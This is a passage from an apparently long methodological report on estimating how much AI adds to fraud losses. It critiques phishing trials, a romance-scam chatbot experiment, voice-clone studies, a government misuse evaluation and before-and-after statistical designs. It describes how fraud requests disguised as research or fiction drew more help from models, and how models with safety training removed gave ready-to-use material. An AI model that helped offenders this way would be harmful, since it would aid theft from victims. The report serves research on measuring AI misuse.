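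AI's effect on the typical offender may matter little for total losses. Suppose 1,000 forum members each take $5,000 a year from victims, while ten scam compounds each take $20 million. The forum members make up 99 percent of the operations but account for only about 2 percent of the losses. If AI did not help the forum members but raised the compounds' takings by a tenth, losses would rise by $20 million, four times what all the forum members take. The forum studies are therefore good evidence that AI has not transformed small-scale cybercrime, but weak evidence about total fraud losses.

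Company records, interviews and the software itself together provide strong evidence that professional gangs use AI, but they don't show how much more the gangs steal as a result. The gangs' own records might show this. OpenAI saw daily reports in which scammers listed each target and the amount they hoped to take, and the 007TG suite logged workers' hours. If police seized such records from several compounds, researchers could make the same kind of before-and-after comparison as with payments to AI vendors, but using takings per worker. That would come closer to measuring R for offenders who use AI, although a manager might well introduce new software at the same time as new adverts or a new type of scam.

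## Controlled experiments on AI-assisted deception

An experiment can separate the effect of AI from that of other changes because the researcher controls who gets which message. In a randomized trial, each participant has the same chance of getting an AI-written message rather than a human-written one, so the groups differ in age, caution and experience only by luck. With enough participants, a large difference between the groups' responses can be attributed to the messages.

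Such a trial measures the effect of AI on one step of a fraud while everything else stays the same. The researcher fixes the number of messages, makes sure they arrive and usually stops once a recipient clicks. The trial covers only part of the success rate per attempt, which is one of the four terms that make up total loss.

### Phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities. They told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, sent each person one of four kinds of phishing email, chosen at random, and recorded who clicked the link. The click rate was 12 percent for an ordinary spam email, 54 percent for an email by human experts, 54 percent for emails that an AI system researched and wrote without help,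 and 56 percent when a person could correct the AI's work.

The system used two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o to research people online and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write to them. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same four rates, so it is not evidence about newer models.

Heiding and colleagues describe the AI emails as 350 percent better than the control email, which was a spam email they had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The AI emails mentioned the recipient's own work and offered a research collaboration. The experts got the same click rate by sending every recipient in their group the same email about research assistant jobs. The gain over spam probably came from offering people something relevant, which doesn't require AI.

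Compared with the experts' email, AI seems to add nothing to the success rate of phishing while greatly reducing the cost. Had the trial left out that email, it would have suggested that AI more than quadruples the success rate. The researchers spent about 34 minutes per target when they did the same work by hand for four people, whereas the automated system cost about four cents per email. An offender who already writes good emails would save time, and victims would lose more only if the offender used that time to defraud more people. An offender who had only sent crude spam might also get more clicks. Which comparison matters depends on what the offenders who adopt AI would have done without it.

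The trial was also too small to establish that AI and experts are equally good. With about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers received 268 emails, one to three each, and 12 people, or 11 percent, clicked a link. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made any difference. It also provides little evidence about which models are most dangerous. Emails from Meta's model got eight clicks out of 91, and those from OpenAI's GPT got none out of 33, but at the overall rate of about 4.5 percent per email, 33 emails would get no clicks about a fifth of the time by chance.

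Heiding and Lermen call the 12 people compromised, although they had only clicked. One of them, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of its regular phishing training. Small AI models running on the researchers' own computers used public information about each target to write a personal email. A senior researcher did the same for 100 people, spending seven minutes on each. Other employees got a generic email, either an AI-written survey invitation or a human-written password warning.

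| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

The paper gives 10.0 percent for AI personalisation because it divides by emails sent, while its other three rates use emails delivered.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That figure comes from comparing different kinds of people, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom they had found nothing online. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information online. About 7 percent of these people clicked on the AI-written version and about 5 percent on the human-written one. Compared with these rates, AI personalisation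 raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to just over 2.

The human writer did more than twice as well as the AI but was far slower. At $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use in their calculations, each click would have cost about $2.70 with the human's emails and about $0.30 with the AI's. An offender might therefore reasonably choose the AI, even though its emails were less persuasive.

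Larger commercial models would probably have narrowed the gap. The click rates might also have been higher if the university hadn't warned employees a week earlier that phishing training was coming. On the other hand, the researchers had arranged for their emails to bypass the spam filter.

Earlier trials also found that AI did no better than human writers. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested GPT-4 on 112 people. The AI's emails had click rates of up to 44 percent, and the best human-written emails had rates of up to 79 percent, according to Czybik and colleagues. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024) covered a university workforce of about 9,000 and found that AI emails could match human-written ones.

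### Romance scams

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers build a relationship with someone over weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 had other roles, such as manager, money launderer or AI specialist.

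From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. This is much stronger evidence of adoption than forum posts, although the researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts rather than at random.

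In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on making contact and building trust. Gressel and colleagues think AI could take over this work. Their abstract applies the 87 percent figure to scam labour in general. Nobody they interviewed reported that AI had completely taken over trust-building or an entire scam. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to AI models, and that senior staff handle the final stage, when the victim sends money.

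The researchers then ran an experiment on the trust-building stage. Each of 22 participants chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI system built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which added typing errors and delays to seem human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten participants (46 percent), and the human persuaded four (18 percent). Participants also rated the AI higher on trust questionnaires, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

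The difference in compliance is only six people. It would be significant at the 5 percent level in an exact test for paired data only if everyone who installed the app the human recommended also installed the one the AI recommended. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so people may simply have preferred one of them.

The human partners were a weak baseline because they had six hours of training, whereas a scammer in a compound may have months of practice and face violence for missing quotas. Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI, and one described it as "a very good listener". The AI may have outperformed the human partners mainly because it gave participants more attention, which a compound could also do by making its scammers work longer shifts.

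The experiment compared full automation with a human who had no AI. The scammers in the interviews use AI to help them write, but they don't yet use full automation. To measure the effect of writing help, researchers would need to compare trained people with and without ChatGPT.

### Cloned voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with commercial software. In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. They said yes about 80 percent of the time when one clip was a clone of the voice in the other. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes 11 percent of the time. The listeners didn't know the speakers, so the results may not apply to familiar voices.

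The other 300 listeners judged single clips, correctly identifying 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices. Listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) were even worse at telling clones from real voices, labelling 58 percent of clones and 62 percent of real voices as human. They were much better at recognizing AI voices that weren't copies of a particular person.

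*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell AI voices from human speakers reading the same scam scripts. They classified only 37.5 percent of the clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. But the test used only 16 clips, from two AI voices and two people, so quirks of those voices could explain the result.

These figures can't supply the missing error rates for victim surveys, because the listeners knew that some clips were fake and had to choose an answer, whereas a victim may never think of AI. Barrington and colleagues' numbers would give a detection rate of 61 percent and a false-positive rate of 33 percent. Gallup found that 12 percent of scams reportedly involved AI, and correcting that share with these rates would make it negative.

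None of these studies measured whether people would send money. Tens of thousands of Americans lost money to someone posing as a relative in 2017, before cloning tools were widespread, so a frightening story and a bad phone line can be enough. To measure what cloning adds, a trial would have to tell the same story to people's families, using either a cloned voice or an ordinary impostor, and record what they did. Such a trial would be hard to justify ethically.

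### The AI Security Institute's evaluation

Mai and colleagues tested AI models without any victims. They wrote sequences of 12 requests for three scenarios covering romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. Each scenario had versions for three kinds of offender: a person with few technical skills, a person with good technical skills and an organised group. They ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 models, and another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers from one to six on two scales.

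Actionability measures how much of an answer an offender could use straight away. On this scale, 88.5 percent of answers scored one or two, meaning a refusal or generic information, and 5.6 percent scored four or more, meaning ready-to-use material. Among models altered to remove their safety training, 22.5 percent of answers scored four or more. Information access measures how much an answer improves on a basic web search, and 67.5 percent of answers scored one or two. Disguising the requests as research or fiction raised the average score by about one point on each scale, while the offender's skill made little difference.

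The researchers conclude that the information from text models helped fraudsters relatively little unless they put a lot of effort into getting around safeguards. They note that they had no direct comparison with people using a search engine.

The models came from five companies:

- Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.1
- OpenAI: o4-mini and a version of it for online research
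- xAI: Grok-3 and Grok-4
- Mistral: three standard models and one with its safety training removed
- Meta: a small Llama 3.1 model with its safety training removed

All of these date from 2025 or earlier. By December 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Very few answers in the evaluation scored five or six, because those grades required a model to build tools that carry out tasks largely by themselves, which Mai and colleagues considered beyond the models of the time. Current models can build such tools, so the old scores are a poor guide to how much they could help an offender if their safeguards allowed it.

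The institute's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, goes further than the paper by stating that safety training, not capability, determines the risk. The paper shows that safety training matters a great deal, and newer or larger models didn't generally score higher. But among models that reason before they answer, longer reasoning was associated with more help for the offender.

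The low scores are compatible with what the 34 insiders said. The evaluation measured how much a model could teach someone planning a fraud or prepare for them, but the scammers already had playbooks and training, and wanted fluent messages in other languages.

### From a click rate to total losses

Heiding and colleagues estimated how much money an offender could make from the click rates they measured. They found no credible figure for how often a click leads to a payment, so they used rates from legitimate online marketing, which range from 0.6 to 7.9 percent, and assumed that each success brings in $136. An offender in a low-wage country would have to target 2,859 people at the highest rate, or 54,123 at the lowest, to recover the cost of building the AI system. The number of targets needed therefore varies nineteenfold depending on the rate used, and the experiment can't narrow that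 range.

An invented example shows what can happen after people click a phishing link. A gang sends 100,000 phishing emails a month, and AI doubles the click rate from 2 to 4 percent. Without AI, 5 percent of those who click enter their bank details. The extra people who click because of AI are more doubtful, and only 3 percent of them enter their details. With or without AI, the bank blocks 40 percent of the payments, and the gang has enough mule accounts to move at most 75 payments a month.

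| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emails delivered | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People who click | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| People who enter bank details | 100 | 160 |
| Payments the bank would let through | 60 | 96 |
| Payments the gang can move | 60 | 75 |
| Total loss at $2,000 each | $120,000 | $150,000 |

Clicks double, but total losses rise by only 25 percent. The gang might steal more by choosing the 75 richest victims. If that raised the average loss to $2,200, total losses would rise by 37.5 percent.

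The effect on the country's total phishing losses is even smaller. If gangs like this one cause 40 percent of those losses and other gangs don't use AI, the 25 percent increase in what these gangs steal raises the total by 10 percent. If a quarter of the extra money comes from people whom other gangs would have defrauded anyway, the total rises by 7.5 percent.

A trial can also understate the importance of AI. Suppose the AI emails are no more persuasive than the gang's old ones, but the gang can send ten times as many for the same money. A randomized trial would find no effect, yet the gang would reach its limit of 75 payments and losses would again rise by 25 percent. That limit might well hold for a few months, but over a few years the gang could use the money it saves on writers to get more mule accounts, and losses could grow much further.

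To get from these experiments to marginal uplift, researchers would need several quantities that the experiments don't provide:

- the share of scam attempts in which offenders use AI, and what the same offenders would have sent without it
- the number of extra attempts that AI allows each offender to make
- the share of people who pay after they click or reply, and how much they lose, for AI and human messages separately
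- the number of payments that gangs can cash out, and how quickly they can increase it
- the extent to which victims, banks and email filters adapt as AI messages become common
- the share of extra victims whom other offenders would have defrauded anyway

The experiments also leave out fake investment adverts. None compares a video like the one that deceived the retired teacher in Ohio with an ordinary advert for the same platform.

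Researchers could fill one of the gaps fairly cheaply by using the fake phishing emails that universities and companies already send their staff as training. The linked page could have a password field and count how many people start typing in it, without storing what they type. If staff were randomly assigned AI-written or human-written emails, researchers could test whether people who click the link in an AI-written email are as likely to start typing a password as those who click the link in a human-written one.

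## Before-and-after comparisons and natural experiments

A trial with volunteers measures only one step of a fraud, so to estimate AI's effect on total fraud, researchers have to study what happened once offenders could use it. The easiest way is to compare figures from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. McKinsey's *Phishing with AI is cybersecurity’s new hook* notes that the number of detected phishing sites rose by 138 percent after the release. According to The Decoder, the security company SlashNext reported a 1,265 percent rise in phishing emails since the last quarter of 2022 and linked the rise to tools like ChatGPT.

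Neither comparison allows for growth that would have happened anyway. McKinsey's chart shows the number of phishing sites rising from 2019 onward, reaching about two million in 2022 and nearly five million in 2023. The size of the rise also depends on the end date. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted 3.76 million sites in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, McKinsey would have found a much smaller rise by ending its comparison a year later, even though offenders had better AI by then.

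### A break at ChatGPT's release

An interrupted time series analysis allows for earlier growth. The analyst fits a line to the counts from before an event and extends it past the event as an estimate of the counterfactual. The usual equation is:

reports in week t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × After + β₃ × weeks since the event + error

"After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. β₀ is the level at the start, β₁ is the weekly growth before the event, β₂ is the jump in level when the event happens, and β₃ is the change in weekly growth afterwards. β₂ and β₃ measure the effect of the event only if the old trend would otherwise have continued and nothing else changed the count at about the same time.

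*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025; later retitled *Unintentional Consequences*) used this method to look for a break at ChatGPT's release. One of its two data sets comes from Chainabuse, a website where people report cryptocurrency scams, and runs from January 2021 to 10 October 2023. Luu and Samuel fitted the basic equation, then a second model that controls for Bitcoin's price and allows each week's error to depend on the previous week's.

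| Weekly scam reports | Basic model | 95% interval | Second model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level at the start (β₀) | 528.9 | 360 to 698 | 870.2 | −376 to 2,117 |
| Weekly growth before release (β₁) | 4.2 | 1.3 to 7.2 | 2.3 | −8.3 to 12.8 |
| Jump at release (β₂) | 721.7 | 416 to 1,028 | 700.1 | 58 to 1,342 |
| Change in weekly growth (β₃) | 10.2 | 0.3 to 20.1 | 13.6 | −10.2 to 37.4 |

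In the basic model, reports had reached about 950 a week by the time of the release, so a jump of 722 is a 76 percent rise. By October 2023, the fitted line is at about 2,300 reports a week, twice what the old trend would have given.

The second model is more trustworthy because it accounts for weekly counts tending to stay high or low for several weeks at a time. The basic model treats each week as independent evidence, which makes its estimates look more precise than they are. In the second model, the jump is still statistically significant, though its true size could be anywhere from 58 to 1,342. The change in growth is not significant, yet Luu and Samuel describe a sustained rise in crypto scams.

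The paper also tests whether the series is stationary, which means roughly that it returns to a stable pattern after a shock instead of drifting. It uses the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which supports stationarity only if the result is well below zero. The printed result is 14.531, presumably with a minus sign missing. Even −14.5 would be odd, because in the paper's second model about 65 percent of any deviation carries over into the next week. With that much persistence, about 145 weeks of data should give a result nearer −5. The test may have used daily figures instead. Even a sound test wouldn't settle much, because a stationary series can still jump for reasons unrelated to AI.

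The weekly series also seems to be missing more than 100,000 reports. Luu and Samuel give the number of reports as 281,115, but the fitted values from the basic model add up to about 163,000. In a regression of this kind, the fitted values have the same total as the data. The same check on their other data set gives a close match.

### Where the scam reports came from

Chainabuse opened on 18 May 2022 with "hundreds of reports", according to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022). Luu and Samuel's series begins more than 16 months earlier, and the fitted line implies nearly 50,000 reports from before the site opened. Almost all of those must therefore have entered the database later, through bulk imports or from users who reported old scams. When ChatGPT came out, the site was only 28 weeks old and was probably still gaining users.

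Some of those users may have come from a rival site, BitcoinAbuse. For *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (2024), Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues collected most of BitcoinAbuse's reports and estimated what share of each year's total they had. This makes it possible to compare the two sites.

| Average reports a week | 2022 | January to early June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chainabuse (Luu and Samuel's fitted line) | 920 | 1,900 |
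| BitcoinAbuse (scaled up from Gomez and colleagues) | 1,290 | 630 |
| Both sites | 2,210 | 2,530 |

Chainabuse's reports doubled while BitcoinAbuse's halved, and the total for both sites rose by only about 14 percent, so people moving from one site to the other could explain much of Chainabuse's increase. The comparison is rough because yearly averages don't show when BitcoinAbuse's decline began, and the two data sets could overlap if Chainabuse had already imported some of BitcoinAbuse's records.

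In early June 2023, BitcoinAbuse began sending its users to Chainabuse. TRM Labs (2023), which runs Chainabuse, announced on 11 October that it had bought BitcoinAbuse and combined all the earlier reports on one platform. It also announced 17 new partners, including digital wallets whose users could report scams. Luu and Samuel's data end on 10 October. The redirection alone would have raised the count for the last 18 of the 45 weeks after ChatGPT's release, and therefore the estimate of β₃.

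Some reports also don't describe fraud. BitcoinAbuse did not check what people submitted, and Gomez and colleagues found that three of its six categories consisted mostly of spam, such as adverts for services. Their sample doesn't include Chainabuse, but a change in the amount of spam could affect the number of reports on any open reporting site.

Other things changed in late 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, which could have led to new scams and made people more willing to report old ones. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* records a sharp rise in conversation-starting text scams between 2022 and 2023, when phishing kits were also spreading.

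AI is unlikely to have had an effect so quickly. β₂ would measure such an effect only if, within days, offenders adopted a new chatbot and defrauded people with it, and the victims noticed and reported the fraud. The retired teacher in Ohio paid scammers for eight months before she found out. Hao and colleagues found that AI-written spam increased steadily after the release, with no sudden jump. A gradual effect like that would appear mainly in β₃, which is not significant in the second model.

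Smoothly accelerating growth can't explain the whole jump either. Two straight lines would fit such a curve badly near the break, which would create a false jump in the estimate. But with the change in growth that Luu and Samuel found, that false jump would be only about 90 reports a week. Something fairly abrupt probably happened around the end of 2022, but a change in where people reported would fit the data at least as well as AI.

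Luu and Samuel's other data set comes from AbuseIPDB, a site that lists internet addresses involved in attacks. It contains about 464 million reports from January 2022 to October 2023. Weekly reports jumped by 1.12 million, or about 24 percent, at ChatGPT's release and then stopped growing. Many of these reports come from software such as Fail2Ban, which, according to AbuseIPDB, detects repeated attempts to break into a server and reports the address automatically. According to AbuseIPDB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, one account can report the same address every 15 minutes. The count can therefore rise because more servers have started reporting, and it is weak evidence about scams that work by deceiving people.

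Luu and Samuel didn't include a control series, though they acknowledge that one would strengthen their analysis and that readers should interpret causality with caution. Reports of thefts in which nobody deceives the victim could have served as the control. For example, some malware replaces the address that a user copies and pastes to make a cryptocurrency payment. If reports of that malware had jumped by the same proportion as reports of romance scams, the site's growth would have been a better explanation than AI.

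### Comparing two groups

A difference-in-differences analysis builds the comparison in from the start. Researchers find one group that an event affected and another that it didn't, and subtract the change in the second group from the change in the first. With many places and periods, they usually estimate the effect from an equation like this:

Y(i,t) = α(i) + γ(t) + δ × Exposed(i) × After(t) + error

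Y(i,t) is the count for place i in period t. α(i) accounts for permanent differences between places, γ(t) accounts for changes that affect every place equally, and δ is the estimated effect. The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. The event must also not affect the comparison group.

Suppose AI models become fluent in the language of country A but not in that of country B. Reported scams rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a month in A and from 1,000 to 1,200 in B. The difference-in-differences estimate is (1,500 − 1,000) − (1,200 − 1,000) = 300. If reports would have risen equally in both countries without AI's new fluency, that fluency caused 300 extra reports a month in A, a fifth of its total.

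A change in the reporting rate would produce the same figures. Suppose that before the change each country had 10,000 scams a month and victims reported 10 percent of them. The table shows two possible explanations for what happened in country A.

| Afterwards | Actual scams | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, if scams increased more | 15,000 | 10% | 1,500 |
| Country A, if only reporting increased more | 12,000 | 12.5% | 1,500 |
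| Country B | 12,000 | 10% | 1,200 |

In the second row, the number of scams grew equally in both countries, and AI had no effect on fraud. This scenario is realistic because a chatbot that has just become fluent in a language can help victims write complaints and offenders write scams. Adding more countries wouldn't solve the problem if reporting rose wherever AI became fluent.

### Apple's tracking change

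*Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025) examines a much more abrupt change. On 26 April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By March 2022 only 17 percent of users had agreed. The change did not affect Android phones. Fraudsters can use personal data to impersonate people or choose targets, so if the change made such data scarcer, fraud should have fallen relative to trend in places with many iPhones.

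The researchers estimated the share of iPhones in each US zip code from the phones of people who visited local shops and banks before the change. The average was 46 percent. They then counted complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from January 2019 to June 2022 and estimated this equation:

expected complaints = exp(zip code effect + county-and-month effect + β × iPhone share × After)

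The exponential makes the model compare percentage changes, which makes sense when some places have far more complaints than others. The zip code effect controls for anything about a place that doesn't change over time. The county-and-month effect limits comparisons to zip codes in the same county in the same month, so a local news story or a new state law can't distort the result if it affects the whole county equally.

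After the change, a zip code whose iPhone share was ten percentage points higher had about 6 percent fewer complaints than it would otherwise have had. In the Federal Trade Commission's data, identity theft reports fell by 2.5 percent and all Consumer Sentinel reports by 1.1 percent for a similar difference in iPhone share.

Bian and colleagues could not observe whether trends would have stayed parallel after April 2021 without the change, so they tested this assumption indirectly. In the quarters before the change, complaints did not move differently in areas with more iPhones. Afterward, complaints fell in categories where stolen data matters, such as credit reporting and debt collection, but did not fall significantly for mortgages and student loans. Identity theft reports containing words related to data misuse fell by 7.2 percent, while other identity theft reports did not fall.

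They also asked whether the effect could have appeared within two months, as it did. After the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, complaints about the company surged within three months. In a 2021 government survey, 44 percent of identity theft victims discovered the crime within a day and another 33 percent within a month. This evidence supports the timing for identity theft, but it wouldn't for an investment scam that unfolds slowly.

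A second event, in 2017, worked in the opposite direction when Congress repealed privacy rules for internet providers before they took full effect. Complaints then rose by about 4 to 6 percent more in areas with one standard deviation more exposure to providers that collect a lot of data. Unusual traits of iPhone owners would not easily explain this.

### What could still bias the Apple estimate

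iPhone owners tend to be richer and better educated, and the pandemic affected rich and poor areas differently. The researchers moved the supposed date of the change to the months when the government sent out its first two rounds of relief payments, and found no similar drop. But when they allowed areas with different incomes, education, ages and unemployment to follow different paths after the change, the estimated effect shrank by as much as half. It stayed negative. I​t is still possible that some difference they didn't measure accounts for part of what remains.

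The data also measure complaints about financial companies, which are only a rough guide to fraud. About half concern the three big credit bureaus, and incorrect information on a credit report can be a clerical error. The results were similar when complaints about the bureaus were left out.

People in some communities are less likely to complain after a fraud. Adjusting for this raised the estimated fall from 6.1 to 6.9 percent. But the adjustment uses a fixed weight for each zip code, so it can't correct for a reporting rate that changes over time, as it does in the invented example. Bian and colleagues argue that Apple's prompts would, if anything, have made iPhone users more aware of data misuse and more likely to complain, which would hide part of the effect.

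The main sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release, so AI-written complaints can't have affected it. When the researchers extended the data to the end of 2023 and then 2024, they found larger effects, which they take as a sign that the benefit grew. That evidence is weaker because the use of AI to write complaints was by then spreading unevenly. If the areas where Shin and colleagues found it appearing first also have fewer iPhones than their neighbours, complaints there would have risen for reasons unrelated to tracking.

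Displacement could make the effect look too large. If a fraudster gives up on an iPhone owner and defrauds an Android owner instead, the count falls in one group and rises in the other, but total fraud doesn't change. Bian and colleagues point out that if this happened within zip codes, the effect should be largest where there are many Android users to switch to. But they found it was strongest in areas where most people had iPhones. This doesn't rule out fraudsters switching to victims in other places.

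The same uncertainty affects their estimate that Apple's change saved American consumers $274 million a year. They multiplied the 1.1 percent fall by five, because about half of American smartphones are iPhones, then by the 83 percent of users who declined tracking and by $6 billion in reported losses. The 1.1 percent already reflects that some users agreed to tracking, so multiplying by 83 percent seems to discount for them twice. Without that step, the figure would be $330 million. The estimate for reports with a financial loss is significant only at the 10 percent level, so the data are also compatible with no saving. Scaling a difference between areas up to a national total also assumes that areas with no iPhones would have seen no effect, and displacement would make that assumption false.

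Despite these doubts, the study is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, mainly because any rival explanation has to account for differences between neighbouring zip codes as well as a change over time.

### Languages that models learned later

AI has no equivalent of the iPhone share, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in most of the world at once and an offender can work from anywhere. Researchers studying other crimes have had more clearly defined events to work with, such as the reformulation of the painkiller OxyContin and police action against attack-for-hire websites. No published study seems to use any of the following designs to estimate AI's effect on fraud.

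Models wrote fluent English and Russian before they wrote fluent Estonian. A researcher could compare fraud against Estonian speakers and Russian speakers in Estonia, before and after models became good at Estonian. The two groups share banks, police and phone companies, so a change in bank security would affect both, unlike in a comparison between two countries.

Reporting is the most likely weak point, for the reason the invented example shows. Different gangs may also target the two groups, and a war or a police raid abroad could affect only one of them. The researcher would need an annual victim survey that records each person's language and keeps the same questions. Native speakers would also have to rate scam-like messages from each generation of models to date the change, because a company's list of supported languages is weak evidence of quality.

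A rise in scams against Estonian speakers might also come from gangs that previously targeted Finns. The result wouldn't carry over to English, because scammers already had plenty of good English scripts. Fluency probably matters most in languages that few offenders speak.

### Italy's suspension and service outages

OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to its use of personal data. Comparing fraud in Italy with fraud in Spain or France during those weeks would be a weak test of whether ChatGPT increases fraud, because many of the people who defraud Italians work in other countries and were unaffected by the block. Scammers in Italy could also get around it with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. The block also deprived Italian victims of a tool for checking messages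 and writing complaints.

The effect would have been too small to see in any case. If offenders in Italy committed 20 percent of the fraud against Italians, 10 percent of that fraud involved ChatGPT in April 2023, and losing ChatGPT cut the success of the offenders using it by a quarter, fraud against Italians would have fallen by 0.5 percent for four weeks. To detect that drop, a researcher would need to know where the offenders were and when they first contacted each victim, along with far steadier figures than any fraud agency has.

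Chatbot outages happen more often and affect offenders everywhere. A researcher could compare scam messages sent during an outage with those sent at the same hour and weekday in other weeks. Security companies' email filters already record the exact time of each message. The comparison fails if the outage also affects messaging apps or the AI tools that defenders use, which could happen when several services share a data centre. It also fails if scammers can switch to another chatbot.

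A more basic problem is that offenders can wait for an outage to end. If a filter normally catches 1,000 scam emails an hour, the count might fall to 900 during a three-hour outage of an AI service and rise to 1,100 for the three hours after it. In that case, offenders relied on the service for a tenth of their emails, but the outage only delayed those emails. Outages could therefore help to measure how much scam activity involves AI, but they provide very little evidence of how much fraud would disappear if offenders never had it.

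### Changes in safeguards

When an AI company bans a gang's accounts, researchers could compare the gang's takings with those of similar gangs that the company bans a few months later. Gangs banned later are a better comparison group than all other gangs, because they also used AI and got caught. The company would have to share the date of each ban and the evidence linking the accounts to cryptocurrency wallets, so that researchers could trace the takings.

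Companies don't choose the dates of bans at random. They may ban a gang when it is growing fast and easy to notice, and its takings might have levelled off anyway. They may also tip off a messaging platform, which then closes the gang's accounts, and the gang loses money because it can no longer reach its victims.

A general tightening of a model's safeguards affects more offenders, but researchers would need a comparison group that it didn't reach. Some companies release changes to a fraction of users first. If a company chose those users at random, it could compare the scam activity it later detected among them with that among other users, though it would see only activity on its own service.

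Offenders can also switch to other models, including altered open-weight models like those that gave Mai and colleagues the most help. Nobody can withdraw a model that offenders have already downloaded. If fraud didn't change after one company tightened its rules, it could mean that AI doesn't matter to fraudsters or that they quickly found a replacement. Researchers might be able to tell which by using forum posts and records from several AI companies.

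### Frauds that need text or a voice

AI should help fraudsters most when they have to persuade the victim, as in romance scams and fake investments. It should help little with card skimming, in which a thief fits a device to a cash machine to copy cards. Researchers could compare how these types of fraud changed after 2022, using a survey or bank data whose categories stayed the same.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales allows a crude difference-in-differences comparison. In its latest figures, bank and credit account fraud, which may involve no contact with the victim, rose much more than all other fraud, which includes most scams that rely on persuasion. This result, which taken literally would suggest that AI reduced fraud, more likely reflects a bad comparison. Offenders often get account details through phishing, which AI can help with, and gangs may have moved from one type of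 fraud to the other. Banks have also added new checks on transfers that customers make themselves.

Card skimming is a cleaner comparison than bank account fraud as a whole, but it has followed its own trend for years because banks improved their cards and people used less cash. Researchers would need several years of figures from before 2022 to see whether skimming and scams ever moved in parallel.

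Combining fraud types with languages would remove some of these problems. Researchers would compare the gap between scams and skimming in country A with the same gap in country B. In the invented example, suppose skimming reports rose from 400 to 600 in A and from 400 to 480 in B, the same 50 and 20 percent increases as for scams. AI's fluency can't have helped anyone fit a skimming device, so better reporting in country A would be the natural explanation for its larger increases in both types of fraud. If skimming reports had instead risen by 20 percent in both countries, better reporting would be a poor explanation for the extra scam reports, unless chatbots had increased reporting more among scam victims than among people whose cards were copied.

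## Sexual abuse imagery: counting when AI makes the harmful material itself

AI makes the harmful material itself when it generates sexual imagery. In Britain a synthetic image of child sexual abuse is illegal in itself, and real people can suffer because a fake picture of them exists. In fraud, the harm is the lost money, and a scammer who writes with a chatbot could have used a translator or a stock script instead. Much the same is true of AI-assisted hacking.

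AI involvement is easier to establish here because every AI-generated image involves AI by definition, so p is 1 and the attributable fraction becomes 1 − 1/R. R is the number of such images people make with AI divided by the number of fakes the same people would have made without it. R is probably large, but *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that people faked sexual images long before AI, first in darkrooms and then with Photoshop. One forum in the study has 10,566 posts tagged as fakes and 43,981 tagged as AI-generated. The AI-generated posts include images of invented people, so dividing one number by the other wouldn't give R. Even with a good estimate of R, we wouldn't know whether synthetic images change the amount of other abuse.

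### What the American tipline counts

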